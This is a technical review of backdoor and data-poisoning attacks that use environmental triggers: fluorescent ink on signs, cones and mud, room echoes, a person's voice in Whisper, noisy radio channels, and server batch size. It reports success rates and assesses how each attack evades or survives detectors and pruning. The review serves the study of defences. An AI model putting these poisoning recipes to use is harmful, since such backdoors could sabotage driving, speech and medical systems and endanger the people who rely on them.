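*FRBAT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes an attack on traffic-sign classifiers rather than object detectors. To keep anyone from noticing and removing the trigger before the attack, the attacker paints it on a sign in fluorescent ink, which is transparent in ordinary light and glows green under an ultraviolet torch. To poison the training data, the attacker uses software to add faint green quadrilaterals with random corners to 5% of the images and changes their labels. In purely digital tests on German, Belgian and Chinese signs, the attack succeeded about 97% of the time.

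In a physical test, Wu and colleagues put a painted sign on a tripod and varied the distance and angle. By day, the attack worked 90% to 100% of the time at 1 and 2 metres, and the paper gives no success rates for 3 or 4 metres. At night, it worked at least 90% of the time up to 3 metres and between 50% and 100% at 4 metres, depending on the angle. They explain that the torch's beam spreads out, so too little ultraviolet light reaches the ink from further away. An attacker would have to stand very close to the sign as the car approached.

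The ink hides the trigger from people who pass the sign before the attack. This concealment does not affect a program that examines the model. Such a program would look for a response to a green shape covering about 5% of the picture, which is a fairly conventional patch apart from its changing outline.

### Cones and mud on the road

A lane detector marks the lines on a road so that a car can stay between them. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which mud patches and traffic cones make the detected lines vanish, turn or shift sideways by 60 pixels. An image generator added these objects to 10% of the training pictures, at the points on the road where a small change would most affect the network. The attacker needs access to the training data and must know which type of network the victim will use.

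They tested four networks on CULane, a collection of mostly urban road pictures, again with objects added by software. The table gives success rates for shifting the lines, averaged over the four networks.

| Trigger | Normal light | Shadow | Strong light | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud | 72% | 71% | 72% | 66% |
| Cone | 72% | 71% | 70% | 69% |

Mud lost more of its effect at night than cones did, presumably because brown mud is hard to see on a dark road. These percentages are the share of lane-line points that a network places within 20 pixels of the attacker's false position. The LaneATT network placed 74.2% of points within 20 pixels of the real line on clean pictures and 74.2% within 20 pixels of the false one on pictures with mud, so the backdoor was about as accurate as the network's ordinary lane detection. Some of the decline at night is unrelated to the trigger. The clean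 accuracy of another network, RESA, also fell from 85% in normal light to 77% at night.

Liao and colleagues also put real cones on four closed roads and took 100 pictures by day and night. The attack on LaneATT succeeded 57% of the time. With real mud, in 50 pictures, it succeeded 62% of the time. They don't separate day from night in these results, so the lighting comparison uses only edited pictures. Adding rain, blur or obstructions to the cone photographs with software lowered the success rate to between 45% and 49%.

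Their tests of stealth are harder to interpret. They had no backdoor detectors designed for lane detection, so they ran three programs that look for manipulated or computer-generated images. These flagged fewer than 3% of the poisoned CULane pictures. The most successful program caught 59% of the pictures from an earlier attack with mud-like spots, but it missed 97% of the pictures with a plain white square in the corner, so a low detection rate is weak evidence that a trigger is well hidden. An AI model that can describe pictures flagged something odd in 6 of 100 pictures with cones and 3 of 100 with mud, which is better evidence that the triggers look natural.

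The tests on the finished model were closer to standard defences. Fine-tuning LaneATT on clean data lowered the attack's success rate only from 74% to 64%. Pruning 400 of the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer lowered it to 16%, but clean accuracy fell from 74% to 21%. This fits the prediction that pruning works badly when a trigger shares neurons with ordinary objects. However, Liao and colleagues didn't report the same test for the white square, and lane detection may need most of those neurons anyway.

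### A rider who disappears

Some experimental driving systems contain a video world model, a network that predicts the next camera frames from the previous ones. Another network uses these predictions to plan the car's path. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) poisoned a world model so that it would predict an empty road when a delivery rider in yellow was coming towards the car.

The attack uses eight-frame clips from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. The attacker edits a rider in yellow into the first four frames and leaves the last four, which have no rider, unchanged. The model learns from these clips that riders in yellow disappear. The attacker doesn't alter the planning network or the driving paths it learns from.

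With 5% of the clips poisoned, the rider was missing from all four predicted frames in 92.5% of tests. In 86.2% of tests, the rider disappeared and the planned path also continued forward when the car should have yielded. The model without a backdoor made both mistakes in 12.5% of tests. When the tests included clips with the rider in only some of the first four frames, the rate at which the backdoored model made both mistakes fell to 64.8%.

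Shuai and colleagues worked entirely in software, without filming riders or driving cars. They compared planned paths but didn't simulate what would happen next. They matched the rider's lighting and reflections to each scene, but an edited rider may still differ from a filmed one in ways a network can learn. The paper doesn't give the number of test clips, so it is hard to know how precise the percentages are. It reports no tests with backdoor detectors.

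### Common triggers and rare ones

An attacker who chooses an everyday object as a trigger risks the accidental activations that Wenger and colleagues found with hats and headbands. Shuai and colleagues tested this risk with similar objects and found that a rider in blue caused the combined failure 24.6% of the time, and a yellow bicycle 31.4%. If a developer's test cars met one rider in blue per hour, the planner would fail to yield about 246 times in 1,000 hours.

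Cones have the same problem. Liao and colleagues found cone-like shapes in only 129 pictures in their clean dataset, and mud in none. They kept their triggers visibly different from such shapes and, using a measure of image similarity, estimate a false-positive rate of 8.2% on ordinary pictures. But a car passing roadworks may have dozens of cones in view, and Liao and colleagues accept that some false alarms are inevitable outside the laboratory.

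A blue square or a picture of a bomb on a stop sign is unlikely to activate a backdoor by accident, but a road worker could see it and remove it. Fluorescent ink avoids both problems, but someone has to stand beside the road with a 120-watt ultraviolet torch. The attacker in *BadDreamer* doesn't have to place anything, but in a city where a delivery firm dresses its riders in yellow, the riders would activate the backdoor every day, at times and places the attacker didn't choose.

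A developer who noticed these failures could easily conclude that the poisoned world model just needed more training on cyclists, because the model without a backdoor sometimes failed too, with one yellow rider in eight.

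## Rooms, background sounds and voices as triggers

Nobody can cut an echo out of a recording the way they could, in principle, crop a traffic cone out of a picture, because the echo of each word overlaps the words that follow. A room's echo has all three of the properties that the word "environmental" covers, so it is a difficult test for detectors, but when a detector fails, it is hard to tell which property caused the failure.

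### How a room changes a sound

If someone claps once in a room, a microphone records the clap and then a series of fading echoes. For an ideally short clap, this recording is the room impulse response. It depends on the size of the room, the materials of its surfaces and the positions of the person clapping and the microphone.

Speech behaves like a long series of tiny claps of different loudness, each followed by its own echoes. The microphone records the sum of them all, which is called a convolution:

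$$y_n=\sum_k h_k\,x_{n-k}$$

Here $x$ is the sound at its source, $h$ is the room impulse response and $y$ is the recording. The same formula describes a radio signal that reaches a receiver by several paths.

Suppose the source has three samples, with values 8, 4 and 2. In this room, the sound arrives at full strength, then at half strength one sample later and at quarter strength one sample after that, so $h=(1,\,0.5,\,0.25)$.

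| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sound | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| First echo | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second echo | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Recording | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0.5 |

Echoes in a room change every sample after the first and make the sound last longer. Speech recordings often have 16,000 samples per second, and echoes can last over a second, so each recorded sample may combine thousands of earlier samples from the source.

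The change also depends on the source. Here the room added 0, 4, 4, 2 and 0.5. If the source had been 0, 8 and 0, the same room would have added 0, 0, 4, 2 and 0. A burst of birdsong would add the same values to any recording, even one in which nobody spoke. An echo adds nothing to silence, so a defender has no separate sound to look for.

### A backdoor that responds to one room

A model may learn a tone as its trigger from edited recordings, but when the attacker plays that tone through a loudspeaker, the room's echoes distort it and the model may no longer respond. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Devil in the Room*, used this distortion as the trigger. In their attack, TrojanRoom, the attacker poisons the training data, then walks into the chosen room and speaks, without bringing any equipment.

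The attacker can't openly measure the room's response, so TrojanRoom estimates it from the room's dimensions, its wall materials and the positions of the speaker and microphone. These give the reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade to a millionth of its energy. In the five rooms tested, the estimated reverberation times were within 0.06 seconds of the measured ones, which ranged from 0.56 to 1.97 seconds. A neural network trained on about 58,000 responses from other rooms then generates artificial responses for the target room.

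The attacker convolves some training recordings with these room impulse responses and gives them the target label. Developers often add echoes to training data to prepare a model for real rooms, so the attacker's echoes may not look suspicious. TrojanRoom poisons only one class of recordings from outside the system's normal list, such as an unused command or a stranger's voice. The full trigger is therefore the room combined with that command or voice, so ordinary users of the room shouldn't activate it.

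Chen and colleagues tested the attack on two tasks, recognising spoken commands and identifying speakers, with three networks for each. The smallest room measured about 3.5 by 3.2 metres and the largest 9.4 by 7.2. In the main tests, a loudspeaker played recorded speech 1.5 metres from the microphone. With a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack succeeded 93% to 99% of the time for commands and 97% to 100% for speakers, and clean accuracy fell by less than 3 percentage points.

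These tests used real echoes but played the speech through a loudspeaker. When five volunteers spoke live from the same distance, success rates ranged from 43% to 95% for commands and from 86% to 100% for speakers. An attacker who relied on a spoken command would therefore have less reason to expect success than the main results suggest.

The researchers also moved the loudspeaker to 41 places in one room, and success with commands ranged from 63% to 98%. Success was lowest close to the microphone, where the voice is much louder than its echoes, and remained high more than 5 metres away. Adding or removing chairs made little difference, but rearranging the desks and chairs lowered success sharply.

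To test whether the backdoor would also respond to other rooms, the researchers measured the acoustic responses of five more rooms, each similar to one of the originals, and used software to add their echoes to speech. A backdoor trained for one room worked in a similar room 37% to 69% of the time for commands and 42% to 92% for speakers. The rates between dissimilar rooms were usually much lower, so a model trained this way has learned something about a particular room, not just that echoes are present.

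Thirty volunteers also tried to pick out the triggered recordings from a mixed set of 20, after listening to examples of clean and triggered ones. They identified 22% of the recordings with the room's echo, compared with 50% to 87% of those with four older triggers, which included a tone and a burst of background noise. Chen and colleagues don't report how many clean recordings the volunteers wrongly picked, so it is unclear whether 22% is better than guessing.

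Another test used two liveness detectors, VOID and LCNN, which are designed to distinguish a person speaking from a loudspeaker. It measured their equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a detector makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Guessing gives 50%. On a standard collection of genuine and replayed speech, the rate was 19% for VOID and 13% for LCNN. On live speech with and without the TrojanRoom trigger, the rates were 42% and 39%. A person spoke whether or not the trigger was present, so there was no replayed sound to detect. An attacker who speaks in person can get past these detectors for the same reason.

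### Rain, birdsong and inaudible sounds

Triggers that are separate sounds are easier to make. In *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, Xin, Lyu and Ma (2023) used software to mix rain, a whistle or birdsong into 5% of the training recordings for models that recognised ten keywords. The attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time, and a 0.1-second burst of rain worked more than 90% of the time. In a separate test, they recorded people speaking while real cicadas sang and report that the attack still worked well. They didn't test any backdoor detectors.

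Like hats and traffic cones, rain activates the backdoor whether or not the attacker wants it to. Xin and colleagues mention thunder, a rarer sound that would make a backdoor harder to discover but also harder to activate.

An attacker can choose when to activate a backdoor by playing a sound that people don't notice. Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, built such a trigger from faint frequency patterns to which speech models are especially sensitive. In one version, the trigger had about 44% of the power of the background noise. They judged it inaudible from such measurements rather than from a listening test. An ordinary loudspeaker can play the trigger continuously. The attacker can't predict when someone will speak, so the poisoned training recordings contain the trigger at random points.

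Room acoustics weakened this attack too. When the researchers played recordings that already contained the trigger in two offices and a flat, the attack on a keyword model succeeded only 41% to 50% of the time. Convolving the training triggers with simulated room responses raised success to between 80% and 91%. When three volunteers read keywords aloud while a loudspeaker played the trigger, the attack succeeded 35% to 41% of the time without the simulated responses in training and 65% to 72% with them.

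These figures are for an attacker who only poisons the data. If the attacker also controls the training, success on live speech rises to between 73% and 76%. Simulating rooms does improve the attack, but even when the attacker controls the training, the trigger fails about a quarter of the time.

### A person's voice as the trigger

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that activates when a particular person speaks, so nobody needs to add a sound or choose a room. An attacker could use public recordings of a politician or chief executive to target them without ever being near them.

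The attacker has to control a model's fine-tuning. The main experiments used Whisper, a speech-transcription model made by OpenAI. In the first phase, Whisper learns to identify speakers as well as transcribe them, by minimising

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{transcription}}+0.3\,\mathcal L_{\text{speaker}}.$$

In the second phase, the attacker relabels the target's speech with the phrase "I am hacked" and mixes in correctly labelled speech from other people. Two minutes of real speech from the actor Judi Dench and 18 minutes of imitation speech from a voice-cloning program were enough.

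Across three training runs, the medium-sized Whisper model produced the phrase for an average of 90.2% of 190 clips of Dench that the attacker hadn't used in training, and for 1.7% of clips of other people. Attacks that used four other actors' voices as triggers had average success rates of 50% to 68%. The backdoor also raised the share of wrong words on one collection of clean speech from 6.7% to 13.2%, which a customer comparing the model with the original Whisper would probably notice.

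Krčo and colleagues used existing recordings throughout and didn't ask anyone to speak live. They also used software to imitate poor recording conditions:

| Condition | Average success | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original clips | 90.2% | 14.3 points |
| Background noise | 81.4% | 27.7 points |
| Echo with a reverberation time of 0.3 seconds | 83.5% | 25.4 points |
| Telephone band, 300 to 3,400 Hz | 53.2% | 49.0 points |

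The average for the telephone band is misleading. With only three runs, a mean of 53% and a standard deviation of 49 points mean that at least one model responded to fewer than 3% of the clips. The attack therefore nearly failed in one run and did much better in another. The smaller drops for noise and echo are also hard to interpret when the runs differ so much. The 0.3-second echo is shorter than the echo in any of the five TrojanRoom rooms, so the test doesn't show how the attack would perform in a room with a longer echo.

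The wrong person's voice can also activate a backdoor. For each target, the researchers tested 16 people whose voices a speaker-recognition network rated among the most similar. The medium Whisper model trained to respond to Naomi Watts produced the phrase for 10.9% of these people's clips, and 10 of the 16 activated it at least once. Similar voices almost never activated a model trained on Michael Sheen. Measured similarity did not fully predict which voices would activate a backdoor. In the large Whisper model trained on Dench, for example, two people accounted for all 22 false activations among speakers with her accent.

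Krčo and colleagues tested two defences but no backdoor detectors. Fine-tuning Whisper on clean speech lowered the attack's success rate to 2.3% or less, even when the clean speech didn't include the target. Qwen2.5-Omni, which combines audio with a language model, was harder to repair. Fine-tuning it on one clean dataset lowered the success rate of its backdoor for Watts only from 51% to 46%.

The other defence disguises the speaker's voice before transcription. One method alters the frequencies that give a voice its character, which reduced the success rate of Whisper's Watts backdoor to 3.4%. When the attacker added disguised recordings to the training data, the success rate on disguised speech rose to 99.1%. A stronger method transcribes the words and generates a new recording in a different voice, but the attack still worked 53% of the time when the attacker prepared for it in a similar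 way.

Detectors that rely on the separability assumption also have trouble with this trigger. After both training phases, Dench's speech formed a separate group in Whisper's internal activations. But a model trained to distinguish speakers would probably form separate groups for many people's recordings, so such a group would not by itself indicate a backdoor.

### What backdoor detectors found

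The tests on room echoes and inaudible sounds lacked a comparison with an equally extensive trigger unrelated to the environment. *GDBACK* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on speaker identification that comes close to providing one. Software applies the same filter to each poisoned recording. Like a room, the filter convolves the whole recording with a fixed response, but it only delays some frequencies more than others, without changing their strength. With the main settings, it delays sound at 4,000 Hz by about 12 milliseconds and the lowest frequencies by only about 0.1 milliseconds.

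With a poisoning rate of 5%, this attack succeeded 95% to 100% of the time across three networks and two speech datasets. The networks had learned a specific filter, since moving its centre from 4,000 Hz to 3,500 or 4,500 Hz reduced success to below 2%. The trigger also worked when a phone played the audio to a computer a metre away, with success rates of 96.5%, 99% and 78% for the three networks.

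The table compares how the three triggers fared against standard backdoor defences.

| Defence | Room echo | Inaudible added sound | Digital filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse score (flagged above 2) | 1.94 | 1.40 and 1.59 | 1.71 |
| Spectral Signatures | Found 1.2% of poisoned commands and 18.9% of poisoned speaker recordings | Not tested | Not tested |
| STRIP | Not tested | Clean and triggered inputs had similar scores | Not tested |
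| Pruning | Disabled the backdoor only when ordinary accuracy also collapsed | No setting removed the backdoor without a noticeable loss of accuracy | Weakened the backdoor substantially only with a noticeable loss of accuracy |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Backdoor remained after pruning and fine-tuning | Not tested separately | Backdoor remained almost unchanged |

Neural Cleanse missed all three, including the trigger that existed only in software. For the room echo, its usual search did not converge, because it looks for a fixed pattern and an echo changes with the speech. When Chen and colleagues made it search for added noise instead, the backdoored model scored 1.94, close to the cut-off, and a clean model scored 1.31. A slightly lower cut-off wouldn't have helped, because the noise pattern for the real backdoor was larger than most of the others. TrojanRoom also responds to only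 one source class, so they had to search every pair of labels. This took 90 searches for ten commands and would have taken 9,900 for 100 speakers, so they tested only the command model.

The inaudible sound is a fixed pattern, so Neural Cleanse could in principle have reconstructed it, but the pattern extends across the recording and may have been too large an edit to stand out. Like the echo, the digital filter has no fixed pattern to reconstruct. These failures can therefore be explained by how much of the recording each trigger covers and how it combines with speech, and none of them requires the trigger to come from the environment.

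The Spectral Signatures result for the room echo has the same weakness as the earlier tests on sunglasses and bandanas, where most of the target's examples were poisoned. If 10% of the training data was poisoned and the ten commands were equally common, the formula from that section gives a poisoned share of

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1+0.9/10}\approx53\%$$

under the target label. Only about 6% of the command recordings it flagged were poisoned, far fewer than random choice would have produced at that share.

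The pruning results fit the prediction that natural triggers share neurons with ordinary inputs. The clean training data for TrojanRoom also contained echoes from real rooms, so the neurons that respond to echoes were probably active on ordinary speech. Removing up to 80% of the neurons barely affected the backdoor. When pruning was followed by fine-tuning, both the backdoor and ordinary accuracy held up until almost no neurons were left. Again, though, the digital filter gave a similar result.

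Chen and colleagues also tried to remove the echo from incoming speech with four audio filters. Cutting off high and low frequencies left the attack's success rate above 75% for command recognition and 99% for speaker recognition. Lowering the sampling rate or storing each sample less precisely weakened the backdoor, but also made ordinary recognition less accurate. Converting the sound to a coarser description of its frequencies and back lowered the attack's success rate to 73% for command recognition and had almost no effect for speaker recognition.

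Xiong and colleagues report a more extreme case. Removing everything above 3,400 Hz reduced two networks' clean accuracy to below 14%, but the attack success rate stayed above 96%. This is surprising because the trigger filter has its strongest effect at 4,000 Hz. A network that misidentifies nearly everyone might identify many people as the target even without the trigger, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened with the high frequencies removed.

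Echo cancellation defends against room triggers by trying to remove the room's echoes. Chen and colleagues found that it greatly weakened their backdoor. Ordinary accuracy held up when users spoke close to the microphone but fell sharply when they spoke from further away. The method also needs an echo-free copy of the speech for comparison, which a voice assistant listening to someone across a room doesn't have.

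## Radio channels and serving conditions as triggers

A radio signal picks up echoes and noise on its way to the receiver, as speech does in a room. Conventional receivers use fixed methods to undo these changes. If a neural network does this instead, its behaviour has to depend on the state of the link, so an attacker can hide a backdoor that certain link conditions trigger.

### Sending pictures with two networks

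A conventional transmitter compresses a picture, adds spare bits so that the receiver can correct errors, and turns the result into radio waves. In semantic communication, an approach that researchers are developing for sixth-generation mobile networks, a pair of neural networks replaces most of these steps. The encoder $f$ turns a picture $x$ into a list of symbols $z$, which are complex numbers that set the strength and phase of the radio wave. The decoder $g$ turns the symbols that arrive, $\hat z$, back into a picture. Between the two is the channel:

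$$\hat z = Hz+n$$

The gain $H$ describes how the link strengthens, weakens or shifts each symbol, and $n$ is the noise.

Developers train the encoder and decoder together, with a simulated channel between them. For each picture, the program draws a random gain $H$ and random noise $n$ and passes the symbols through the formula. It then adjusts both networks to reduce the average squared difference between the original and decoded pixels. Wan, Cheng and Shen (2025), in *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction*, point out that $H$ and $n$ affect every adjustment, because the decoder has to learn to counteract them. An attacker can therefore train the decoder to do something else when $H$ and $n$ take particular values.

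A simple calculation shows how easily a decoder could recognise a noisy link. Engineers express the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, and at 15 dB the signal has about 32 times the power of the noise. At −15 dB, the noise has about 32 times the power of the signal. The encoder always sends symbols with the same average power, say 1, so the average power at the receiver is

$$1+0.03=1.03\ \text{ at 15 dB},\qquad 1+31.6=32.6\ \text{ at −15 dB}.$$

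In one set-up that Wan and colleagues tested, the encoder turns the 3,072 pixel values of a small colour picture into 512 symbols. The average power over 512 symbols varies by only about 4% by chance, so a single picture is enough to distinguish the two conditions.

### Noise and fading as triggers

Wan and colleagues trained systems to decode pictures normally until the link reached a chosen state, and then to output the attacker's picture $x_a$ regardless of what the sender had transmitted. The trigger can be a particular noise level or a particular pattern of variation in the gain, such as Rayleigh fading, in which the signal reaches the receiver by many indirect paths and no direct one, so its strength fluctuates at random. Even if fading leaves the average power unchanged, the decoder can still recognize the trigger from the fluctuations between symbols.

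Training minimises a joint loss with the same two parts as in ordinary data poisoning:

$$\min_{f,g}\;\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\Big[\underbrace{\ell\big(g(H_a f(x_i)+n_a),\,x_a\big)}_{\text{attack loss}}+\underbrace{\ell\big(g(Hf(x_i)+n),\,x_i\big)}_{\text{clean loss}}\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the number of pictures, and $H_a$ and $n_a$ are the gain and noise of the attacker's channel. There is no trigger function $T(x)$ like the one in earlier attacks, because the attacker leaves $x$ unaltered, sends it through a different simulated channel, and gives $x_a$ as the correct answer. The attacker must control the training program, since the channel is part of the program and not of the dataset, so posting poisoned pictures online wouldn't be enough.

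The main tests used the noise trigger, with ordinary transmission at 15 dB and the backdoor at −15 dB. The table gives the results for one of three compression settings. Picture quality is measured as peak signal-to-noise ratio, where a 10 dB increase means one-tenth the squared error. Wan and colleagues measured accuracy by running a separate classifier on the decoded pictures, and counted the attack as successful when the classifier recognised the attacker's picture.

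| Dataset | Quality without and with backdoor | Accuracy without and with backdoor | Quality of the attacker's picture | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54.8 and 54.1 dB | 99.7% and 99.7% | 61.4 dB | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 42.0 and 44.3 dB | 95.0% and 95.2% | 51.4 dB | 100% |
| ImageNet subset | 30.0 and 29.0 dB | 83.3% and 83.7% | 43.8 dB | 100% |

The backdoored CIFAR-10 system produced better ordinary pictures than the clean one, so differences between training runs may well affect picture quality more than the backdoor does. The attacker's picture came out sharper than any other because the decoder has to memorise only that one and can draw it without any information from the signal.

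On CIFAR-10, a poisoning rate of 1% was enough for the attack to succeed at least 99.99% of the time. At that rate, about one image in each batch of 128 was sent through the attacker's channel. The fading trigger succeeded 99.64% of the time in Rayleigh fading. On a link with constant gain, the same system decoded images normally, and the classifier's accuracy was 77%, compared with 74% for a clean system.

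The noise trigger also worked on three older systems from other research groups. One of them corrects for the channel's gain before decoding, which doesn't remove the noise, though it might interfere with a fading trigger. Another was trained to work at any level between 0 and 20 dB, and Wan and colleagues put the trigger at −2 dB, just outside the range a customer would probably test.

All of these experiments are simulations in which software generated the fading and noise from the same standard formulas for training and testing. Real links also suffer from interference and imperfect equipment. Success rates dropped when triggers on traffic signs were real instead of pasted into the image, and when TrojanRoom was tested on live speech instead of played recordings. This suggests that a 100% success rate in simulation would also drop over a real link.

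Wan and colleagues present the backdoor's activation by natural changes in the link, without the attacker's help, as an advantage. But it also means that the attacker can't choose the moment, as with a delivery rider in yellow. A user whose link often became noisy enough to activate the backdoor would receive the same unrelated picture each time, and would probably complain. Wan and colleagues also warn that, when one transmitter serves many users, a user other than the target may have a similar link and activate the backdoor. Their motivating example is an attack that hides a tumour in a medical scan. The attack in their experiments replaces every picture with the same one, so it could swap a patient's scan for a stored healthy scan but couldn't erase a tumour from the patient's own.

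### Would the standard detectors work?

In a revised version of the paper, Wan and colleagues explain why they expect five existing methods to fail, but they don't report testing any of these methods on their backdoored systems.

They argue that Neural Cleanse can't find a trigger that is a statistical property of the channel, because it looks for a fixed pattern of pixels. That is true if the defender searches for changes to the picture before transmission. But the decoder's input is a list of numbers that already includes the noise, and a defender could search for changes to those numbers. That search might still fail, because Neural Cleanse looks for an unusually small mask, and the noise affects every symbol. A decoder also has no list of labels whose masks the defender could compare. Both problems would remain if someone added the noise by editing a file.

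Wan and colleagues' argument about STRIP is less convincing. They say that blending pictures can't disrupt a trigger that doesn't depend on pixels. That is true, but STRIP treats an answer that survives blending as the warning sign. If the sender transmitted several blended pictures over a link in the trigger state, the decoder should return the attacker's picture every time. The receiver's classifier would give the same confident answer each time, which STRIP would flag. The test would find nothing while the link was good, and catching the trigger would require extra transmissions over a link that is already poor.

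Activation Clustering sorts training examples by label, so it can't be applied directly to a system that outputs pictures. This limitation is unrelated to the trigger. It would also apply to BASS, an earlier attack that targets the same kind of system by putting a visible pattern on the picture.

Wan and colleagues argue that removing the backdoor with Fine-Pruning would damage normal transmission, because the neurons behind the backdoor also help the decoder cope with ordinary noise and fading. The pruning tests on room echoes make this plausible, but a decoder trained only at 15 dB may have few neurons for dealing with very strong noise.

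The fifth method, Grad-CAM, makes saliency maps that highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced a network's answer. The picture contains no trigger, so its saliency map should not reveal one.

### Noise titration

Wan and colleagues propose a test called noise titration, in which the defender feeds the decoder pure noise and gradually makes it stronger. A clean decoder should produce shapeless output, while one with the noise backdoor should start to produce the attacker's picture once the noise is strong enough.

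To turn this into a number, they pass each decoded picture to a classifier $\Omega$ and count how often it is confident of its answer. For noise of strength $r$ and $N$ random samples $\delta_i$, the score is

$$\pi_r=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\Big[\max\Omega\big(g(r\,\delta_i)\big)>\chi\Big],$$

where $\max\Omega$ is the probability of the classifier's most likely class and the bracket counts 1 when that probability exceeds $\chi$. They set $\chi$ to 0.8. If the classifier is more than 80% sure of 90 out of 100 decoded pictures, the score is 0.9. As the noise gets stronger, the score of the backdoored decoder reaches 1 sooner than that of the clean one.

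The paper compares a clean decoder with a backdoored one but gives no false-alarm rate over many clean systems. That rate matters because a classifier can assign high confidence to a meaningless picture, and the paper reports that the clean decoder's score also rises, though more slowly. A defender could avoid the classifier by checking whether different samples of noise produce the same picture.

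Wan and colleagues don't specify which trigger the tested decoder had been trained on. A picture that appears once the noise passes a certain strength is what the noise trigger should produce, and they report no separate titration test for the fading trigger. Another of their experiments suggests that such a test would probably miss a fading backdoor. When they varied only the noise on a link with constant gain, the fading backdoor succeeded less than 10% of the time at every noise level. At the noisiest settings, the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to 9.9%, about the rate of guessing among ten classes, so the decoder was receiving little except noise. Weak noise with no signal might resemble a faded signal more closely, but they didn't test that combination.

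A defender could look for the fading trigger more directly by sending test pictures through simulated Rayleigh fading. Radio engineers use a small number of standard fading models, so trying each at several noise levels would take relatively little computation. If a backdoor were tied to one of them, the system would return the same picture for every transmission. But the attacker could choose an unusual pattern of fading, or a combination of fading and noise that no standard test includes. The paper also warns that an attacker who knew about titration could train the backdoor to ignore it. Titration also doesn't remove the backdoors it finds.

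### Earlier attacks on radio systems

Backdoors for radio go back at least to Davaslioglu and Sagduyu (2019), in *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine Learning*. Their target was a classifier that identifies a signal's modulation, the scheme by which it carries data, for example in order to admit only one kind of transmitter. Each signal consists of 128 points on a plane, and the trigger turns all of them through the same angle $\theta$:

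$$(I,\,Q)\;\longrightarrow\;(I\cos\theta+Q\sin\theta,\;\,Q\cos\theta-I\sin\theta)$$

Here $I$ and $Q$ are the coordinates of a point. The attacker applies this turn to some training signals, gives them the target label, and later transmits signals with the same turn.

They tested the attack on a classifier for two kinds of modulation. With 100 poisoned signals, 10% of the total, it succeeded more than 90% of the time at every noise level, and accuracy on clean signals hardly changed even with 400. The signals came from a public dataset, and the researchers applied the turn in software. In terms of the three properties, the trigger covers the whole signal and looks natural, because real links turn signals too. But it is closer to a colour filter on a photograph than to an echo, because the attacker adds it deliberately before transmission.

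Davaslioglu and Sagduyu tried to make a network ignore the trigger by randomly rotating the training signals, but accuracy on clean signals fell from 80% to 52%. Rotating the incoming signals as well reduced it to 37%. They also tried to detect poisoned signals from the activations of the network's last hidden layer. An outlier test worked poorly when few signals were poisoned. Clustering worked much better, separating poisoned from clean signals with over 98% accuracy when 80 were poisoned.

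This supports the prediction that a trigger covering the whole input does not necessarily cause problems for methods that rely on the separability assumption. However, the 98% figure overstates how well a real defender would do. The researchers reduced the activations to two or three dimensions, then trained a classifier to separate the groups using examples already marked as poisoned, which a real defender would not have.

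Objects can also act as triggers for radio systems. Millimetre-wave transmitters send narrow beams, and finding the best direction by trying them all takes time. *LIDAR Data for Deep Learning-Based mmWave Beam-Selection* (2019) shows in simulation that a network using laser scans of the surroundings can cut this search by a factor of 12 when the view is clear and by a factor of 2 when it is blocked. Wan and colleagues mention an attack on a similar network, which uses the user's location to choose a beam. The attacker places objects nearby to make the network choose a poor one.

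### Batch size on a server

The conditions on the computer that runs a model can also form part of a trigger. *Capacity Overflow* attacks mixture-of-experts models, which save computing time by splitting some of their layers into several small networks called experts. The model cuts each picture into patches, converts them into lists of numbers called tokens, and sends each token to only one or two experts. To keep the work even, each expert accepts a limited number of tokens:

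$$C=\frac{N}{E}\times c$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the whole batch, $E$ is the number of experts and $c$ is a setting called the capacity factor. With 8,000 tokens, 8 experts and a capacity factor of 0.3, each expert processes at most 300 tokens, and any further tokens skip that layer.

The attacker trains a backdoor into an early layer and then trains a later layer to cancel its effect. The cancelling works only if the later layer processes nearly all tokens. The capacity factor, which limits how many tokens that layer processes, stays high for batches of up to 32 images, so the backdoor remains hidden. When a batch has 128 images, the model's code lowers the factor to 0.2 or 0.3, many tokens skip the cancelling layer, and the backdoor takes effect.

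Besides the right batch size, the attack requires a bright patch of 16 by 16 pixels in the bottom right corner of the picture. The attacker therefore still has to edit the input, and somebody who looked at the picture could see the patch. But they couldn't tell from the picture alone whether the patch would have any effect, because that depends on how many other pictures the server is processing.

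With both conditions met, the attack succeeded 76% to 87% of the time across two kinds of model and two datasets. In small batches, the patch worked less than 9% of the time. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. The attacker must control the whole training process, and the attack poisons 20% to 25% of the data.

The attacker also supplies the code that lowers the capacity factor. This code is essential because the formula scales capacity with batch size, so a larger batch alone causes no overflow. Developers sometimes lower the factor to save time, but they then normally drop the least important tokens, whereas the attacker's code drops the most important ones. Without this reversal, attack success at a capacity factor of 0.3 fell from 84% to 42% for one model and from 87% to 69% for the other. Someone reviewing the code might well question the reversal.

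*Capacity Overflow* reports that the models evaded Neural Cleanse, STRIP, Fine-Pruning and Activation Clustering, as well as two more recent detectors, BAN and UNICORN. But all of these tests used small batches and a high capacity factor, conditions in which the patch hardly worked. STRIP flagged between 3.5% and 9% of triggered pictures, but the model usually classified these pictures correctly, so there was little to detect. Neural Cleanse scored two of the four models above its cut-off of 2 but identified the wrong label in both. The paper counts these as misses, but a cautious customer would probably have rejected both models.

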